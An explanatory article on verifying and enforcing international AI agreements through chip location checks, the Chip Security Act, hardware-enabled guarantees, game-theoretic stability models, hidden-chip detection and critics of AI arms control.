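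A chip smuggled from Singapore to Shenzhen, some 2,600 km away, could not answer a server in Singapore in less than 17 milliseconds, even at the speed of light. The smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot speed it up. In practice, the response time sets a looser limit on the chip's distance, because signals move through optical fibre at about two-thirds of the speed of light, cables rarely run straight, and network equipment adds delays. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University puts the best achievable accuracy at about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is accurate enough to distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen, but not to tell neighbouring data centres apart.

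The timing locates whichever device holds the key. If someone could extract the key from the chip, the check would no longer establish where the chip was. Even this modest mechanism therefore depends on some tamper resistance.

CSET's full assessment, *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), cautiously favours location checks. It concludes that regulators could introduce them at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", and that they would produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive. It also finds significant shortcomings that it says have received too little attention. Its preferred system would combine timed signals with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. A trusted third party, certified by the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, would run the servers.

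Companies have already built tools to locate AI chips. Reuters reported in May 2025, citing two people with direct knowledge, that Google tracks the location of its own AI chips for security. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software covers more than 100,000 processors and assesses their location from communication delays and other server data, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use the software, but it has not given a start date. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the results will support audits by the export-control bureau.

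### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would legally require checks of this kind. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported AI chips. The mechanism need not be in the chip. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that periodic site visits would qualify, and that the bill does not require them to be random or unannounced. An owner with enough warning could move chips before the inspectors arrived.

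The bill is now close to passage. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding it and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The final text was not yet public on 4 December, so the requirements could still differ from those in the March version.

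In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had reacted in private technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says*, 2026).

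Foster wants the bill to pass, he has nothing from Nvidia in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for comment. But his account fits other evidence. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop" and says that prototypes already run on H100s. Nvidia's new rule for neoclouds also makes it harder to argue that basic tracking is infeasible. The trade associations' stronger argument is that nobody has validated the technology on a global scale. Tracking also doesn't stop smuggling on its own. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that the problem is too complex for any one company to solve.

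Location checks restrain buyers but don't bind the United States or its AI developers to any promise of their own. The March version of the bill covers chips that go to foreign countries, so its rules wouldn't apply to an American company filling a data centre in Texas. Even abroad, a location check doesn't show how large a training run is. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says an earlier draft of the bill left stronger measures, such as slowing down a chip, to a later feasibility study.

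CSET wants a single body to keep track of where every exported chip should be, even after the chip changes hands. A similar register could still be useful to an agreement, since inspectors who sample chips for broken seals would need one. For a commitment between rivals, though, the register would also have to include American chips, and China would need a way to check it without relying on the US Commerce Department.

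## What chip-based commitments could do for agreements between rivals

Even an agreement that both sides can check will last only while each prefers it to a race. Aarne and Petrie (2025) model this choice for two rival states or blocs in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, the volume on international security applications.

### When an agreement is stable

The model gives staying in the agreement a value of 1. If one state secretly breaks the agreement, the other abandons it too once it finds out, and both race. The agreement is stable when

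U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

U(W) is the value of winning the race, on a scale where staying in the agreement is worth 1. P(doom) is the probability that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a great-power war or a loss of control over AI. P(W|D) is the probability that the first state to defect wins if there is no catastrophe. Defeat and catastrophe both count as 0, so the left side is the defector's expected payoff.

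Aarne and Petrie think it reasonable to assume that U(W), the value of winning, is at most 1.5 and that P(doom) is at least 0.1. At exactly those values, the agreement holds if the first defector's chance of winning is below 0.74. If U(W) is 2 and P(doom) is still 0.1, that chance must be below 0.56.

If the risk is high enough, even a state that was sure to win would not defect. Setting P(W|D) to 1 gives P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W), which is a risk above one third when winning is worth 1.5 and above one half when it is worth 2. Aarne and Petrie give this threshold as 1/U(W), which does not follow from their inequality. The two formulas agree only when U(W) is 2. If winning were worth 4, the printed formula would give a threshold of 25% instead of the correct 75%.

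Aarne and Petrie concede that a state would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI, so defeat should count for more than 0. If defeat is worth 0.3, the limit of 0.74 falls to 0.68. With a prize of 2, the limit falls from 0.56 to 0.48, so a state with even odds of winning would prefer racing to the agreement.

The value of winning, U(W), is the least certain number in the model. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise between two kinds of state. U(W) is near 1 for states that care little for gains beyond their present position, and between 2 and 10 for states that value extra territory and resources in proportion to the amount gained. Their figure for risk draws on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. But governments will act on their own estimates. If leaders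 set the value of winning at 5 and their chance of winning at one half, they would prefer the agreement only if they thought the risk of catastrophe was above 60%.

The same calculation applies to joining. With a prize of 1.5 and a risk of 0.1, a leading state with an 80% chance of winning expects 1.08 from the race and 1 from the agreement, so it would stay out. It would join if it estimated the risk at more than about 17%, or if the lagging state offered concessions that made the agreement worth over 8% more to it.

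The lagging state would want a guarantee that the agreement preserves the balance of power. Besides caps on training, Aarne and Petrie consider shared access to the best models and a mutual veto, under which each bloc could disable much of the other's computing power. A leading state would much prefer to promise only that its AI will not threaten the other's sovereignty, for example by undermining its nuclear deterrent. Verifying that promise is far harder, because it may require monitoring a country's whole research system. A lagging state therefore has reason to press for the broader guarantee early, while it still has the strength to bargain. It is in the same position as Fearon's declining state, except that the rising state would now have a way to bind itself.

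### Checking compliance or enforcing it

Hardware affects the model mainly through P(W|D), the first defector's chance of winning. If the chips only prove what each side has done, a state can leave the agreement by breaking the rules and withholding proof, but its rival will notice and can respond at once with its own unrestricted chips. The head start is short, so the defector's chance of winning stays near one half.

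Such an agreement can collapse very fast, however, because both sides still own large stocks of chips that can run anything and could immediately use them for the methods they had renounced. In the model, this danger makes the agreement more stable, since a higher P(doom) makes defection less attractive, but it also makes the outcome worse if one side miscalculates.

Chips that enforce the rules prevent this sudden exit. A state would first have to break the controls on its own chips, which could be slow if it had to open them one at a time. But a secret software flaw could unlock them all at once. The rival's chips would still be locked, and the rival might need months to find a way to unlock them. If that raised the defector's chance of winning to 0.9, defection would be worth about 1.2 and the agreement would no longer be stable. The defector could also refuse to sign any rule change that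 would unlock its rival's chips.

Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable if it dealt with the risks, except when a brief violation could cause a catastrophe or win a decisive advantage before anyone could respond. They think that if checks were nearly continuous, such a violation would have to succeed within perhaps hours, which they considered implausible in 2025. That seems too optimistic, because a rival that starts racing within a day still hasn't stopped the violator's dangerous training run.

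The two approaches can be combined. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could block the most dangerous kinds of training outright, while developers share verifiable test results for other powerful models. This would reserve enforcement for violations that the other side could not respond to in time.

### Who can open the lock, and who can close it

A rival must trust that the owner cannot secretly unlock the chips, and the owner must trust that nobody else can use the lock to spy on the chips or switch them off.

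China voiced the chip owner's worry in July 2025, when its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors (hidden means of access or control) in the H20. Nvidia designed this AI chip for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors, and its chief security officer wrote that building in kill switches would be a gift to hackers.

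The regulator published no technical evidence, and Beijing also had an interest in steering buyers towards Chinese chips, so the episode is little evidence about the H20 itself. But it does show that a manufacturer's assurances will not be enough to remove suspicion. Nvidia was selling the H20 as an ordinary chip, and one that openly followed rules signed in part by Washington would attract much more suspicion.

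Open designs would help, because each side's experts could examine them. Aarne and Petrie point to existing open-source security projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra. But publication alone is not enough, since many people suspect that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two published encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie therefore favour the parties working closely together and justifying every design choice to each other, especially for the secure enclosure, which is harder to check mathematically than software.

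If the two blocs cannot work together, each could supply its own guarantee processor. All traffic would pass through both, and the device would lock down if their outputs differed. Each bloc could also build one of two nested enclosures. Aarne and Petrie think the design would still be workable if this duplication raised overhead from, say, 5% to 10%. Duplication would stop either bloc's processor from secretly permitting forbidden work. However, a processor with a backdoor could still shut the chip down by deliberately producing a different output, so the fear of a kill switch would remain.

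Inspectors would also need to check what the factories produce. If they took apart one device in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 doctored devices. A single doctored device would almost certainly get through, and Aarne and Petrie note that one may be enough to steal a powerful model.

The parties must also decide who can change the rules. In Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme, a small group of major states or blocs must all sign each update, so the member most tolerant of risk can block stricter rules. Updates expire after perhaps three months, so that nobody can keep running an old version. But if the signers cannot agree on a replacement, every chip locks down, and any signer could extract concessions by threatening to withhold its signature.

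Letting some of the signers extend the current rules would weaken the threat but would create another loophole. If one signature were enough, a state could approve stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. Requiring two of three signers would let any two refuse to sign an extension until the third met their demands.

If majority voting requires four of six signatures, a state with two votes could be outvoted on a rule that slowed only its own chips. Two rival blocs with three votes each would both have a veto, and neither could change the rules alone. Major powers would probably insist on a similar arrangement, which would leave smaller states with little say unless they voted as a bloc.

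Expiry would be less threatening if chips then fell back on the baseline ruleset described earlier, which Aarne and Petrie compare to a bill of rights. The ruleset would protect small users from censorship and keep essential services running during a dispute. But they expect it to be very hard to build into early versions, and a major state would still not accept indefinite exclusion from frontier research. For individual licences, they suggest that a signature from any one of several major states could be enough to keep a chip running. This would protect an owner from a single hostile government, but a party that broke the agreement could also keep its chips running with one ally's signature.

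### Chips outside the agreement

A state can also evade its commitment without tampering with its locked chips, by moving the work to chips abroad. Export controls already face this problem. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in June 2026 American officials feared Chinese firms had used overseas subsidiaries to buy Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. In November, the Commerce Department announced rules against Chinese companies' use of restricted chips in data centres abroad, according to *Trump Admin Moves to Strangle China's Remote Access to American AI Chips* (Wright, 2026). An agreement would therefore have to cover the computing power that a country's firms rent or own abroad, as well as the chips on its territory.

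New production is easier to watch. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. They think a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today. Open production of unrestricted chips would at least give rivals time to react.

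Existing chips are the bigger gap. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has located only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips at specific facilities. Epoch was looking only for large sites, so a determined search would find more. It also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for.

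Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, because their cooling equipment is large and distinctive. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same sort of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study, whose classifier found every site above that size and missed all four below it. It also assumes nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state actively conceals its work.

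How much hidden chips matter depends on the agreed limit. The surveyed proposals would prohibit training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The table shows how long hidden chips would take to reach three of these limits if each chip ran continuously at 10^15 FLOP per second.

| Hidden chips | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100** | 116 days | 32 years | 317 years |
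| **1,000** | 12 days | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| **10,000** | 28 hours | 116 days | 3.2 years |
| **100,000** | 3 hours | 12 days | 116 days |

Most sites that satellites tend to miss are too small to break a limit of 10^26 FLOP quickly, but a container of chips could break a limit of 10^24 FLOP in under four months. Better algorithms will push the parties towards lower limits, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the other parts of an agreement do.

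The best argument for enforcement over verification alone is that a system that only verifies cannot tell theft from cheating. A government could report that some chips had been lost and then move them to a secret data centre, and missing chips send no proof. A locked chip would not run forbidden work anywhere, and a licensed one would stop when its licence ran out. But neither safeguard applies to the millions of chips that companies have already bought without these features. Aarne and Petrie propose a census of those chips, followed by inspections and, where possible, retrofits.

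### What people and outside devices can add

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features inside the AI chip. Two use separate devices: taps that record data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence agencies.

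Features inside the chip could give the most precise record, but Baker and colleagues doubt that current ones would withstand attacks by a determined state. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security hardware of leading companies. Faults in a chip's circuits usually cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate devices avoid much of this difficulty because engineers can design them for security alone and attach them to existing chips. But they are less precise, and the most thorough taps would require changes to proprietary networking hardware.

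Inspectors could use power sensors to compare the work a developer declares with the electricity its chips consume. They could also rerun random segments of a declared training run on a small cluster that both sides have secured, and check that the results match. A developer might fake records that pass this test, so the method still needs better defences against fraud.

Methods that rely on people are the closest to ready because they need little new technology. Large AI projects involve many people who would have to keep a violation secret. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. But a state could confine a violation to a few loyal staff, and Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce the number of people a project needs.

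These outside methods can replace the chip as a way to prove compliance, but not as a way to enforce it. They would still make chip-based enforcement more reliable, because a state secretly trying to defeat the controls on its own chips would need engineers who might talk. This addresses the main weakness of enforced agreements, which is that they give an advantage to whoever finds a hidden way around them.

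Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. Their scheme combines simple, single-purpose verification hardware in each data centre with a shared facility, checked by both sides, where confidential tests could run. They are much less hopeful about AI-enabled weapons, which are mobile and secret. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, including that developers may be able to train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. If that is true, inspectors will also need to know about small data centres, which Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors would struggle to find.

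### The case against AI arms control

Some critics reject the whole approach. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, with no visible change for an inspector to find. They consider verification almost impossible against an adversary, and want the United States to deny China advanced chips while developing AI as fast as possible. (A note to the article says that Claude 4.7 largely wrote the section containing the category-error argument, which the authors then edited.)

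The argument works well against rules on how people use AI because, as the flexHEG designers accept, a chip cannot recognise malice. It works less well against limits on training, because large clusters of chips are physical objects that states can count. Dodge and Hochberg say that computing time is not amenable to inspections or ceilings, yet their own policy depends on tracking the same chips and restricting cloud access to them. The smuggling cases they cite show that this is difficult, but smuggling is as much a problem for denying chips to a rival as it is for an agreement.

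Dodge and Hochberg argue that a treaty would bind the two sides unequally, because American courts would make American companies comply while the Chinese Communist Party would let Chinese companies cheat. This is a serious objection to relying on written promises, and a reason to build enforcement into the hardware. Hardware enforcement would not depend on either country's courts, although it would have to cover chips made in China too. Dodge and Hochberg also recall that other countries knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did nothing. A system that only detects violations would have the same weakness, whereas a locked chip would still block prohibited work if foreign governments failed to act.

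Dodge and Hochberg's most damaging claim is that China would join an agreement only to gain an advantage, because the two countries want incompatible world orders. If so, winning would be worth far more than 1.5 in Aarne and Petrie's terms, and even with better chips, only a very high perceived risk of catastrophe could keep an agreement stable. But Dodge and Hochberg infer China's motives mainly from its trade record and military plans, neither of which shows how its leaders would weigh a shared risk of losing control of AI. Offering mutual, verifiable limits would test those motives more directly, because a government that wanted only to slow its rival would have reason to refuse limits on itself.

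Denial also works only for a limited time. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's control over key chip technologies has a half-life of five to ten years. Chip-based agreements depend on much the same control, and new hardware may need 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the old, which would use up much of that time.
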